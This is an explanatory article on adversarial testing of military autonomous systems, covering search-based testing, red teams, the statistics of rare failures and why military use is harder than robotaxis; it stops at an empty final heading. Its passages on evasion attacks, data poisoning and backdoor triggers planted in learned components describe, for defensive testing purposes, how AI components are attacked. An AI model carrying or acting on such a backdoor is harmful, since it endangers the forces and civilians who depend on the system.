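# Adversarial testing of military autonomous systems for rare but catastrophic failures

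## What is adversarial testing of a military autonomous system?

Adversarial testing is the search for conditions that make a system fail. Armed forces and their contractors apply it to autonomous systems, which are machines that sense, decide and act in the physical world without continuous human control, such as uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles, submarines and some weapons. In an ordinary trial, testers check whether the system does its job under the conditions its users expect, whereas in an adversarial test a person or an algorithm chooses conditions to try to make it fail. Testers mainly look for catastrophic failures, which cause death, loss of the system or comparable harm. Firing on friendly forces is one example. Most of the public evidence about adversarial testing comes from the United States.

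### One vehicle and its mission

*Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes a simple example that illustrates the basic terms. An uncrewed underwater vehicle must reach several waypoints, avoid obstacles and no-go areas, and keep enough fuel to get to a recovery point. Its sonar covers a 120-degree arc out to 100 metres, and its inertial navigation system estimates its position from its own motion. The vehicle has no map of the obstacles and must detect them with sonar. The no-go areas are mapped but invisible to sonar, so avoiding them depends on how accurately the vehicle estimates its position. The engineers gave it just enough fuel to finish if it meets few obstacles.

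The *system under test* is whatever the test examines. Here it is the decision-making software, running in a simulation of the hull, the sonar and the sea, but it could also be the whole vehicle in real water. The *test space* is the set of all conditions a tester can vary, such as the positions of obstacles, the strength of the current, the mission and its start time. In one study, Mullins and colleagues generated 40,000 scenarios by varying five quantities: the start time, and the latitude and longitude of one obstacle and one no-go area.

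The testers ran each scenario ten times, because a scenario does not fix everything that happens in it. A *disturbance* is anything outside the system's control that the tester or simulator sets at each moment, such as a push from the current or a little more drift in the navigation. In three runs of one scenario, the vehicle once succeeded completely, once stayed safe but failed its mission, and once completed the mission but broke a safety rule. The results differed because of error in the vehicle's estimate of its own position, and the software ignored that error when it planned a route.

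Small changes to the scenario can matter just as much. In another example, the vehicle hit something in a narrow channel. When the engineers moved one obstacle from 0.80 to 0.79 on the map's horizontal axis, the vehicle had room to turn, calculated that the way round was too long for its remaining fuel, and went home. A *performance boundary* is a place in the test space where a small change in conditions causes a large change in outcome.

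A vehicle that goes home early may or may not have failed. Mullins and colleagues point out that a collision is easy to define as a rule a computer can check, but deciding whether the vehicle turned back too soon takes an engineer's judgement. In adversarial testing, an opponent tries to cause failures, so someone has to decide what counts as one before the test starts.

### Who does the testing

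The US Department of Defense divides testing into two parts. One is *developmental testing*, which takes place during design to find and fix faults. The contractor does some of it and government test teams do the rest. Under *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering chooses which programmes need oversight at this stage. The Under Secretary also approves the developmental test strategy for one class of major programme. For the other programmes chosen, the Under Secretary independently analyses the test data and advises whoever decides whether the programme goes ahead.

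*Operational testing* assesses whether a system is fit for service. The same instruction requires a system representative of what the forces will field, trained operators, and realistic conditions that include natural extremes and the threats expected over the programme's life. Each service has its own agency for this work, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the programmes, monitors the tests of selected systems and reports on them.

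Developmental and operational testing overlap. Operational testers may reuse developmental data when it suits their purpose, and the instruction encourages realistic conditions in early testing, while a redesign is still affordable. Adversarial testing can happen during either. Thousands of simulated missions fit most naturally into developmental testing, when engineers can still change the software, while a live opposing force on a test range fits better into operational testing.

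Since 2025 the Department of Defense has also been called the Department of War. *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), on cyber testing, has the new name on its cover, but part of its authority still comes from an instruction issued under the old name.

### Three activities with the same name

People use "adversarial testing" for at least three activities, which reveal different failures. Completing one does not mean a programme has completed the others.

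In an *adversarial search*, an algorithm chooses test conditions to make the system fail. It changes the environment rather than having someone play the enemy. The algorithm moves an obstacle, strengthens a current or lets the navigation drift, runs the mission in simulation, and uses the result to choose its next attempt. This suits failures that come from an unlucky combination of ordinary conditions, which a human planner has no special reason to try. For example, a moderate current, a badly placed obstacle and a long detour might each be harmless to the underwater vehicle, but together leave it without the fuel to get home.

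The enemy in a test has its own goals and a limited set of means. Software can play the enemy, or a *red team* can: people, sometimes with automated tools, who take the opponent's side and try to make the system fail. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, describe an opponent who repeatedly makes it seem that something is close to an uncrewed aircraft, so that its collision-avoidance routine keeps taking over. They suspect that this would work much better than it would against a human pilot. No weather produces such a pattern, so a search limited to wind and obstacles would miss it. Testing against an enemy is the natural way to find failures that happen only when someone tries to cause them.

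Crafted inputs target a single machine-learning component, which is software that learned its behaviour from examples. The tester alters an image or a sonar return, perhaps very slightly, until the component gives a wrong answer. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists sensitivity to small changes in input and the size of the models among the reasons comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many such components. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, most of which have no plain meaning.

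The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) already requires some of this work as part of live fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal its weapons are. The tests must cover evasion, the manual's term for deliberate attempts to deceive an AI system into inaccurate results, and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data that developers use to train or check the system. The manual concentrates on components that learned from labelled examples. It leaves out reinforcement learning (learning by trial and score) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

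Crafted inputs are good at exposing errors of perception, such as software labeling a rock as a mine, but less good at showing what those errors lead to. A wrong label may do no harm if the next sonar return corrects it, and only a test of the whole vehicle can show whether that happens.

These activities overlap, because an enemy can use a crafted input as a weapon and a search algorithm can steer a simulated enemy. An adversarial test reveals only failures that depend on what the tester let the opponent control, so interpreting the results requires knowing what that was.

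### The 2018 proposal

Haugh and colleagues made the case for adversarial testing in defence in a paper for a US-UK technical meeting on AI and autonomy. They worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation under contract to the Pentagon. They sorted current research on testing autonomous systems into four approaches, including adversarial testing.

The other methods on the list show what adversarial testing was meant to do. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that software has a stated property, for instance that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is rotating. Such a proof covers every case, but formal methods work only on software of limited size and cannot prove some desirable properties. Any later change to the software may also invalidate the proof. Cognitive instrumentation measures the software's internal states, so that engineers can tell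 whether a bad action began in perception, in reasoning or in the choice of what to do. Run-time monitoring adds a simpler component that watches the system in use and intervenes when bad behaviour is imminent.

Adversarial testing covers what other test methods miss. Many defence applications need very damaging events to be very improbable. Haugh and colleagues argued that conventional statistical test design cannot give that assurance for a system with an enormous and irregular range of possible states, so they proposed concentrating tests where the system is most likely to perform unacceptably.

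One specific proposal is a test environment that learns. Engineers would put the real autonomy software into a simulated test bed and use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and shifts towards the actions that score well, to select the environmental conditions. The proposal describes the environment as a "thinking adversary" in an asymmetric game. Over many rounds, the environment learns strategies that defeat the autonomous system, while the system learns to counter them.

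The scheme would work roughly like this for the underwater vehicle. The environment program first places obstacles and currents more or less at random, and it earns a reward whenever the vehicle collides or runs out of fuel. After enough missions, it produces more of the conditions that caused those failures, such as a narrow channel with a strong cross-current at the far end. Meanwhile, the vehicle's software learns to avoid that channel, so the environment program has to find another way to make it fail.

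The paper describes the proposal in one paragraph and reports no experiment with it. It does not specify whether the environment chooses its conditions once, before each mission, or keeps acting throughout. This makes a large difference because only an environment that keeps acting can time a sensor fault for the worst possible moment. The paper also leaves unclear whether the system itself learns during the exercise. If the software improves in response to its opponent, the exercise is training as much as testing, and the resulting version is no longer the one whose failures the opponent found. Testers who want to judge a finished design would have to freeze it first.

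Haugh and colleagues caution that testers must know the mission and its setting well enough to rule out impossible circumstances and to estimate how probable the damaging conditions are. For example, the forces can accept a weakness that appears only in heavy rain below −40 °C, because those conditions cannot occur together. They also caution that the fault an adversary exposes may lie outside the software, in flawed training data or in how commanders plan to use the system, which is one reason they wanted instrumentation alongside adversarial testing.

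Search-based testing for defence was under way before this paper. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) had described the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), which Haugh and colleagues cited as an existing prototype. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory was developing RAPT because military test ranges could run very few live tests of increasingly complex machines. RAPT runs the autonomy software in a virtual environment and looks for regions of the test space where performance is poor or changes sharply. Engineers then use the results to decide which physical tests to run first. The 2018 idea of a learning environment was more ambitious, because the environment would act as an opponent with a strategy.

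### The Pentagon's 2025 definition

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines adversarial testing as the use of "simulated adversary forces and AI to identify system vulnerabilities and assess potential impacts". The guidebook recommends that testers attack the system in repeated cycles, vary their methods, and adapt as they learn more about it. It also recommends that they build adversary AI that behaves like a realistic threat, and check that each layer of the system's defences works.

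The guidebook claims two main benefits: better performance against unpredictable opponents, and discovering and fixing vulnerabilities before a real enemy finds them. It also lists secondary benefits, including a better sense of how a weakness would harm a mission and some warning of the tactics an enemy is likely to use. It cites no case in support of these claims, but for a related method, a structured hazard analysis called STPA, it cites a team that found 50 additional safety-critical issues while preparing flight tests of an aircraft under neural-network control.

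The stated limits are reasonable. Assumptions about the enemy may be wrong, staff and infrastructure cost money, and repeated hostile scenarios put wear on the system, so a programme may need spares. The concern about wear shows that these limits were written with physical tests in mind, where hardware faces an opposing force on a range, because a search in simulation causes no wear.

The Department of Defense guidebook covers search in a separate section, "automated outlier search and boundary testing", and includes RAPT there rather than under adversarial testing. It also lists different limits for search, which needs sufficiently representative models and simulations, and extra cost to connect those models to statistical tools. The guidebook covers red teams in a section on testing after the forces have accepted a system, and attacks on learned components in a section on AI models. It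 therefore covers all three activities, but uses the term "adversarial testing" mainly for testing against a simulated enemy. However, the only further reading it offers on adversarial testing is a 2018 paper by Tuncali and colleagues on generating adversarial tests for autonomous vehicles in simulation, which belongs with search.

The guidebook also separates the two methods by the testing problems each helps with. It matches outlier search to safety and the adequacy of testing, and adversarial testing to other problems, including exploitable vulnerabilities. The guidebook is non-binding guidance, so a test planner can combine the methods. But a planner who read only the pages on adversarial testing would prepare the underwater vehicle for a hostile submarine and might never look for the combination of current, drift and detour that leaves it without fuel.

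## Why can ordinary trials not rule out a rare failure?

If an underwater vehicle completes 1,000 missions on a test range without a collision, its makers have good evidence that collisions are uncommon, but little evidence that they are rare enough to accept.

### What a clean record proves

Assume that each trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. One trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n trials in a row all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the failure rate at which a clean record would be a one-in-20 piece of luck:

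(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. So after 1,000 missions without a failure, testers can rule out failure rates above about 1 in 333, but not lower rates.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. A test range that runs 1,000 trials a year would take 300 years to complete them. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of a failure in any one year would be about 1%. A single failure would raise the total to about 474,000 trials.

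A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per sortie matters because a force uses its vehicles far more often than it tests them. If 500 vehicles fly 200 sorties each, they fly 100,000 in total, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| True failure rate | Clean trials needed (95% confidence) | Years at 1,000 trials a year | Chance of at least one failure in 100,000 sorties |
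|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 30,000 | 1% |

Armed forces already deal with failure rates like those in the bottom two rows when they field explosives. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, point out that defence organisations field explosive devices after analyses have put the chance of a catastrophic failure below 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. No test programme could confirm such rates. They offer this as a precedent for autonomous systems, where engineers would combine test results with all the other available evidence to argue that the system is dependable.

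Detonators are an imperfect precedent because analysts can work from known physics to assess them. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems warns that machine-learning components may have no underlying physical model that predicts their outputs. It concludes that such components need more whole-system testing, which the table shows is impractical.

### The RAND calculation for cars

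This arithmetic is best known from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as a trial, Kalra and Paddock found that self-driving cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

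That assumes nobody dies. If the cars do sometimes kill, and testers want to measure the rate to within 20%, they have to wait for about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

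Even with a lower standard of proof, the trials would be very long. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, the cars would need to drive about 64 million miles without a death, and the military range would need 69 years.

They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before release. A decade later, autonomous cars have driven such distances, but in service. The robotaxi company Waymo reports that its cars drove more than 270 million fully autonomous miles up to the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. This is strong evidence about serious injuries on the roads where the cars operate, which are all urban and mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). It does not contradict the 2016 argument, because the evidence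 came after release. Military use makes the problem harder in several ways, one of which is that few weapons gather evidence through daily use as a taxi fleet does.

### Why simulation alone does not solve it

If a simulated mission takes one processor a minute, 1,000 processors can run 300,000 missions in five hours. The number of trials is therefore no longer the obstacle to testing for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

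Measuring a failure rate takes many more runs than putting a ceiling on it. If N random runs produce x failures, the estimate of the rate p is x/N, and its relative standard error is about 1/√(pN). Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 failures, and so about 100/p runs. (The 96 deaths in the RAND calculation come from the same relation, with a looser margin and a stricter confidence level.) If p is 1 in 100,000, the testers need 10 million runs, which take a week on the 1,000 processors. If p is 1 in 10 million, they need a billion runs, which take nearly two years, and the engineers will have changed the software by then. More efficient sampling can cut these totals considerably.

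A second problem is that p depends on the operating conditions as well as the system. Somebody has to decide how often the simulator produces strong currents, fog or a jammed sensor. If a failure needs a strong cross-current, and such currents occur in 1% of simulated missions but 10% of real ones, that failure will happen ten times as often at sea as in the simulator. Even a billion runs would not correct this error, because they would only measure the simulated failure rate more precisely. Sparrow and colleagues reject statistical sampling because they expect the true distribution of conditions to be unknown for autonomous systems, even when no enemy is involved.

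There are probably too many possible conditions for testers to avoid the question of frequencies by trying them all. The Department of Defense guidebook lists ten weather factors, from temperature to sun angle, as well as terrain, traffic, threats and friendly forces. It estimates that the possible conditions and scenarios could easily number in the billions to trillions. That may be an underestimate, since twenty factors with five levels each make 5²⁰ combinations, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. At one minute per run, 1,000 processors would need about 180,000 years to run each combination once. The guidebook suggests that fast simulation can examine trillions of scenarios, but it also says that methods able to cover so many circumstances rely on simplifying assumptions that make them less accurate.

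A tester doesn't need to try every combination to find a fault. Suppose a failure occurs whenever six of the twenty factors are at particular levels, regardless of the other fourteen. A random test in which every level is equally likely will trigger it with probability (1/5)⁶, or once in 15,625 tests. That is one failure about every 16 years on the range, or one every quarter of an hour in the simulator.

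Random simulation therefore works well for finding a failure of this size, but smaller ones are harder to find. A failure that needs ten factors at particular levels occurs on average once in 9.8 million tests. One that needs six factors, each within a band covering 1% of its range, occurs once in a trillion. Five levels per factor are also too coarse to locate a performance boundary as sharp as the one in the underwater example.

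All these counts assume that conditions stay fixed for the whole mission, but disturbances change from moment to moment. If just two gusts are possible at each of 60 moments, there are about 10¹⁸ different sequences.

### Designed experiments

Testers seldom pick their conditions at random. In a designed experiment, they vary several factors at once in a balanced pattern, so that every trial gives information about every factor. For example, a weak or strong current, few or many obstacles, and low or high navigation drift give eight possible missions. After running all eight, the testers compare the average result of the four strong-current missions with that of the four weak-current ones. They can use the same eight missions to estimate the effect of obstacles and to check whether a strong current does more harm when there are many obstacles, which statisticians call an *interaction*.

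The savings grow with the number of factors, because testers can run a well-chosen fraction of the combinations. They can estimate the average effect of each of 20 factors with as few as 64 missions, provided that interactions among three or more factors are negligible. Designed experiments are a very good way to learn how much a strong current lowers the success rate. Pentagon regulations require the use of scientific test and analysis techniques, the wider family of methods that includes designed experiments.

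The 64-mission plan cannot rule out a failure that needs six factors at once, because it assumes that interactions among that many factors can be ignored. The average success rate won't reveal such a failure either. If one combination in 15,625 ends in a collision, the average drops by 0.006 percentage points, which no experiment of a few dozen missions can detect. Analysts usually fit a smooth curve to the results to predict what happens between the tested points, but the curve will be wrong where the outcome suddenly changes from success to failure.

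Sparrow and colleagues doubt that designed experiments can guarantee adequate coverage of an autonomous system's possible states, because they consider those states too numerous, complex and non-linear. They exempt simple systems. Anti-lock brakes, for example, compare a sensor reading with a threshold, and traditional testing works for them because so few things vary.

The Department of Defense guidebook is more optimistic, and calls test coverage the most important challenge that scientific test techniques can address. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a scientific test technique. The guidebook includes sequential testing, in which earlier results guide the choice of later tests, and surrogate models, which are statistical approximations of a system's performance that take little computation to run. A programme that uses these to search for failures is already partway between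 a fixed experiment and adversarial search.

### Combinatorial testing

Combinatorial testing is better at finding failures that depend on a few interacting factors. Testers choose a number t and build a set of tests in which every combination of levels of any t factors appears at least once. One mission with 20 factors contains 190 pairs, so a few dozen missions can cover every pair of levels. Covering every combination of six factors takes at least 15,625 missions, and in practice several times that. That is too many for a test range, but a simulator can run them easily. The full set is guaranteed to produce any failure that always occurs when six factors are at particular levels.

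The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) argues in *Autonomous Systems* that simply driving many miles may miss failures that occur only when several factors combine. It traces a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode to four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. NIST reports that all or nearly all failures in its own and others' research involved no more than six factors, and argues that tests covering all combinations of five to seven factors can therefore provide high assurance.

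Some direct evidence for combinatorial testing comes from automated driving. NIST quotes a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues in which tests covering every three-factor combination found all the types of fault under study, while random and search-based testing did not do so in every experiment. This suggests that adversarial search does not always beat a systematic plan. But three factors were enough to expose these faults, and combinatorial testing should do best on faults of that kind.

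A plausible explanation for the six-factor rule in ordinary software is that a programmer's "if" statement usually checks only a few variables, so only those few need particular values to send the program down a faulty path. A 2019 tutorial from SBA Research, an Austrian research centre, compares faults with 7,685 such expressions and reports that the number of variables involved seems to follow a similar distribution in both. A neural network has no such statements. NIST itself notes that a network's behaviour depends on connections formed from large amounts of data rather than on programmed decisions, which is why older measures of code coverage are of little use. This difference also removes the main reason to expect the six-factor rule to hold for learned components. It may still hold, but the record of conventional software is weak evidence that it does.

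There is also a selection effect. Researchers can count the factors only in failures that somebody has found, and a failure that needs ten factors is much less likely to be found than one that needs only a few.

The tutorial from SBA Research describes other limits, including timing, more complex interactions and the way testers group values into levels. If testers treat all currents between 1 and 2 knots as one level, they may test that level many times without trying the speed that causes the collision. They also have to identify the relevant factors, and nobody could have covered the combination in the fatal crash without first listing the height and angle of a truck. In *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) make the more modest claim that ideas from combinatorial testing "can add confidence", which the evidence supports.

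When a system's behaviour changes abruptly, neither measuring average performance nor testing every combination of a few factors will reliably expose a narrow failure that depends on many factors or on a particular sequence of events. Sparrow and colleagues concluded that testers would need ways to search efficiently for problem areas, and added that even this might not be enough.

### Identical software fails identically

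The 63% figure assumes that the 100,000 sorties are independent. That assumption can be badly wrong for a force whose vehicles all run the same software. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to have identical failure modes, so many could fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment. They call these "coherent failures". Human crews also make mistakes, but a certain sun angle doesn't lead them all to make the same one.

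Suppose that the 500 vehicles fly together once a day for 200 days, and that each day has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a condition that makes them all fail. The failure rate per sortie is still 1 in 100,000, and the expected loss is still one vehicle. But the chance of any failure over the 200 days falls from 63% to 0.2%, and if a failure does occur, all 500 vehicles are lost. If failures were independent, the chance of losing ten or more vehicles would be about 1 in 9 million.

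An average failure rate is a poor guide to how bad the worst day could be. Spare vehicles and backup computers also help less if they run the same software and receive the same inputs as the systems they replace, because they can then fail in the same way.

Real forces will fall somewhere between these extremes. Identical software behaves the same way only when its inputs are similar enough, and vehicles in different places have different views and navigation errors. Navigation errors alone changed the underwater vehicle's results from run to run. A fault that depends on a few centimetres of drift will probably affect one vehicle at a time, but the date, a map error or a widespread loss of satellite navigation could trigger a fault in all of them.

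Trials also provide weaker evidence when they share conditions. If ten vehicles fly side by side on each of 100 days, the testers have 1,000 flights, but closer to 100 independent trials for a fault that the day's weather triggers. The lowest failure rate they can rule out for that fault therefore rises from 0.3% to 3%.

The trigger for a rare failure may occur by chance, but an enemy who discovers it can choose when it occurs. Haugh and colleagues judged rare catastrophic failures harder to avoid in defence than in commercial settings.

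## Why is the problem harder in military use than in commercial use?

A failure that is "harder to avoid", as Haugh and colleagues put it, is not necessarily harder to find. A failure is hard to find if testers need many runs or a lucky guess about the conditions to see it. It is hard to avoid if it stays likely in service even after everyone knows about it. A force may know that its drones get lost when an enemy jams satellite navigation and still have no remedy. But a fault that took years to find may be easy to avoid if it appears only in dense fog and the vehicle can stay in port.

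Their 2018 paper gives reasons for its claim about defence, but no data. Errors have worse consequences in defence, training data need stricter checking, and machines that operate themselves are open to new kinds of attack. Later writers have added more reasons. The reasons vary a lot in strength, and some also apply to robotaxis.

### An enemy chooses the conditions

If q is how often a condition occurs and f is the chance that the system fails in it, the overall failure rate is the sum of q × f over all conditions. In commercial use, q mostly doesn't depend on f. Fog, for example, doesn't become more common because a camera handles it badly. In military use, an enemy who learns that the camera fails in fog will use smoke to get the same effect, so q rises where f is high.

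A failure that an enemy can trigger has no stable probability for testers to measure. Suppose a certain pattern of decoys makes an uncrewed aircraft fail half the time, and something like that pattern turns up by accident on one peacetime sortie in a million. The failure rate from this cause is 1 in 2 million sorties. If an enemy discovers the weakness and arranges the pattern on one sortie in ten, the rate rises 100,000-fold to 1 in 20, although the aircraft has not changed. No amount of peacetime flying could have revealed the second rate, because it depends on what the enemy knows and decides to do.

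To exploit a weakness, the enemy has to discover it, have the means to trigger it, and think the attack worth the effort. Early in a war the enemy may know very little about the software, but it can study any drone that comes down on its side of the front.

The extreme case is a backdoor, which an attacker plants in a learned component by poisoning its training data. The component works normally until a particular trigger appears, such as a marking on a vehicle. The attacker can choose a trigger that is unlikely to appear in tests, then use it on the first day of a war. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls testing against all possible triggers intractable. It recommends making such attacks hard to carry out and, where an attack degrades performance, using run-time monitors to detect the decline. But the attacker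 needs access to the training data, and the National Academies caution that ordinary cyber attacks often matter more than these newer ones.

Military systems can face opponents with a state's resources and large organisations whose main purpose is to defeat such systems. Commercial vehicles have opponents too, including vandals, thieves and hackers, but these seldom have comparable resources or organisation. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires the department's operational test office to judge whether selected weapons have met testing standards in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action".

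An enemy makes failures harder to avoid, but the effect on finding them is more mixed. The test space becomes much larger because it includes everything the enemy might do. However, testers no longer need to know how often a condition occurs before they take it seriously, as long as an enemy could easily produce it.

### How much relevant experience builds up

By June 2026 Waymo's robotaxis had driven 270 million miles and were adding more than 4 million a week, according to *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026).

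Military trials are far smaller. In one of the longest, the T38 Devil Ray, an uncrewed US Navy boat, operated continuously for 192 hours off California without an escort, which Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) describes as a record. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour, the robotaxi fleet drives for about 160,000 hours a week, so it matches those 192 hours roughly every 12 minutes. This was only one trial, and the Navy's total is certainly larger, but even a thousand such voyages would amount to little more than a week of robotaxi driving. The comparison also favors the boat, because it spent much of its time holding position in open ocean, where there is less to decide than on a street in San Francisco.

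The U.S. Navy (2026) announced at-sea tests of seven designs of medium-sized uncrewed ship, starting in June 2026 and due to finish by October. Ships that passed would be eligible for production. If one ship of each design sailed day and night for four months, each would log about 2,900 hours. If a ship had no accidents in that time, the Navy could rule out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates worse than about one every 40 days at sea. Combining the seven records would give a stronger result, but only for faults that all seven designs share.

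Some hours of military use are also less autonomous than they look. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) found from interviews with American and Ukrainian personnel that drone autonomy was improving but still needed a lot of pilot involvement. If a pilot corrects an error before it does harm, the flight may count as a success.

The bigger difference is how well past operation represents future use. A robotaxi's miles this month are a fair sample of what it will face next month on the same streets. An autonomous naval vessel's peacetime patrols are good evidence of how reliable its engines are and how it handles waves and fishing boats, but poor evidence of how it would handle an enemy's jammers.

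This is much less of a problem for a force already at war. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) cites Ukraine as evidence that rapid software changes can influence battlefield results within months. That speed is possible only because crews quickly find out what has stopped working. But combat data also have gaps. When a drone is lost over enemy territory, there is often no record of why, and the enemy may have shot it down.

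### When stopping is not safe

A weapon can make two opposite mistakes: firing at something it should have left alone, or holding fire when it should have fired. Suppose an air-defence system detects an aircraft that is hostile with probability P. Let W be the harm from shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft, and M the harm a hostile one would do if it got through. The expected harm is (1 − P) × W from firing and P × M from holding fire. Firing is therefore the less harmful choice only when

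P > W / (W + M)

If firing at a false target is 99 times as bad as failing to fire at a real threat, the system should fire only when it is more than 99% sure the threat is real. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The right threshold also changes with the situation. A battery guarding an empty runway should require more certainty before firing than the same battery guarding a full barracks.

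A robotaxi faces the same trade-off, but one of its mistakes usually does little harm. If its camera shows something that could be a child or a plastic bag, braking delays the trip by a few seconds. Its designers can therefore accept many needless stops to avoid one death. The designers of an air-defence system don't have that option. Moving the threshold to prevent one kind of disaster makes the other more likely, and only better information about the target reduces both.

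Sofia and colleagues likewise note that, in engineering practice, many civilian systems halt when they meet conditions outside the range their makers have validated. In defence, it is often better to keep operating in a degraded state, because inaction can itself be a mission failure. They add that crewed aircraft may also have to keep working after a fault. This includes civilian airliners, which can't stop in flight, so the difficulty isn't uniquely military.

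The problem is harder in military use because a weapon often lacks a safe default, while a car usually has one. Errors that nobody can undo occur in both settings. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) defines high-stakes systems partly by how little chance they leave for human oversight to reverse an error. That description fits the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, but it fits a robotaxi that kills a pedestrian just as well. Haugh and colleagues named driverless cars as an exception to their observation that AI research had mostly avoided problems with such lopsided consequences.

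When a military system has a safe default, an enemy can exploit it. A drone that flies home whenever it loses its radio link is unlikely to hurt anyone by mistake, but one jammer could send a whole formation home. Haugh and colleagues list resistance to attacks that deliberately trigger fail-safe behaviour as a research need for run-time monitors. Designing the drone to turn back less readily counters the attack but raises the risk that it will hurt someone by mistake.

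These differences make a known failure harder to fix. They also require more testing, because a more harmful failure has to be rarer before anyone should accept it. They don't make failures harder to find in a simulator.

### Reproducing combat on a range

Jamming satellite navigation over a test range can disturb airliners and ships well outside it. Testers can't put families in a street where a live weapon is choosing its targets, so they either disarm the weapon and use actors, or use dummies. Secrecy also limits realistic trials. If a force switches on its best jammer in the open, foreign satellites and ships may record the signal, and the enemy might learn more from the trial than the testers do.

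Tests can include some difficult conditions. GovCIO Media's *Navy Mission Shows Promise of Autonomous Boats for Pacific Ops* reports that the Devil Ray met rough seas, commercial traffic and long periods of limited communications on a voyage that an official said moved testing "closer to the operating conditions that matter". That seems fair, but a weak radio link only partly simulates an enemy who waits for the worst moment to cut it.

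Like militaries, robotaxi companies can't stage every dangerous situation, such as a child running into the road, so they rely on closed tracks and simulation. But they can also introduce their cars to real traffic a few streets at a time, with a safety driver at the wheel. Most military forces have no equivalent way to enter a war gradually.

Commercial test methods may also work less well in military use than their civilian success suggests. Sofia and colleagues argue that methods from the car industry and other civilian fields are a sound base for defence, but that engineers still have to validate them under adversarial conditions. They work at fortiss, a German research institute that offers its services for this work, so they have an interest in finding a gap that more research could fill. The gap very likely exists, though, because few car makers have had reason to test against electronic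 warfare.

### Changes after fielding

Test results apply to the version that testers examined. Sofia and colleagues describe military hardware that lasts for decades but runs software that has to change within days or weeks. They write that a system certified in 2025 will need to run AI models trained on data from 2040 without repeating the full certification process.

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, show how quickly this can happen. The two designs first flew in August and October 2025 (Forecast International, *AI Pilots, Names, Missiles, and Engines*, 2026). The Air Force ordered production of both the following year, while three other firms were still competing to supply autonomy software (Aviation Week, *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics*, 2026). During trials of one design, the aircraft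 switched from one company's autonomy software to another's in mid-air (Cranny-Evans, *Anduril's YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI*, 2026). Being able to replace software this easily is useful when a fault turns up, but hours flown with one package are weak evidence about the decisions another will make.

Robotaxi software and its surroundings change as well. The National Academies list dirt on sensors, shifting landscapes and updates to sensor software among the causes of gradual decline in AI components, and these all affect civilian vehicles too. But a large commercial fleet can check a new version much faster than a small military one. Waymo's fleet has about three crashes involving an injury in every 4 million miles, whereas human drivers would have about 15. If an update made the cars as bad as human drivers, the company would probably notice within a week or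 two. A navy with a handful of ships could wait years for comparable evidence. Even Waymo would be slow to notice a change in its rarest crashes, since its fleet has one causing serious injury or death about every 90 million miles.

Threats change too, a problem much more specific to military use. An enemy who keeps losing to a weapon will look for a way around it, whereas streets don't change in response to robotaxis learning to drive on them. Freezing the software would keep the test results valid, but it would also give the enemy an unchanging system to adapt to.

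### Fleet size and secrecy

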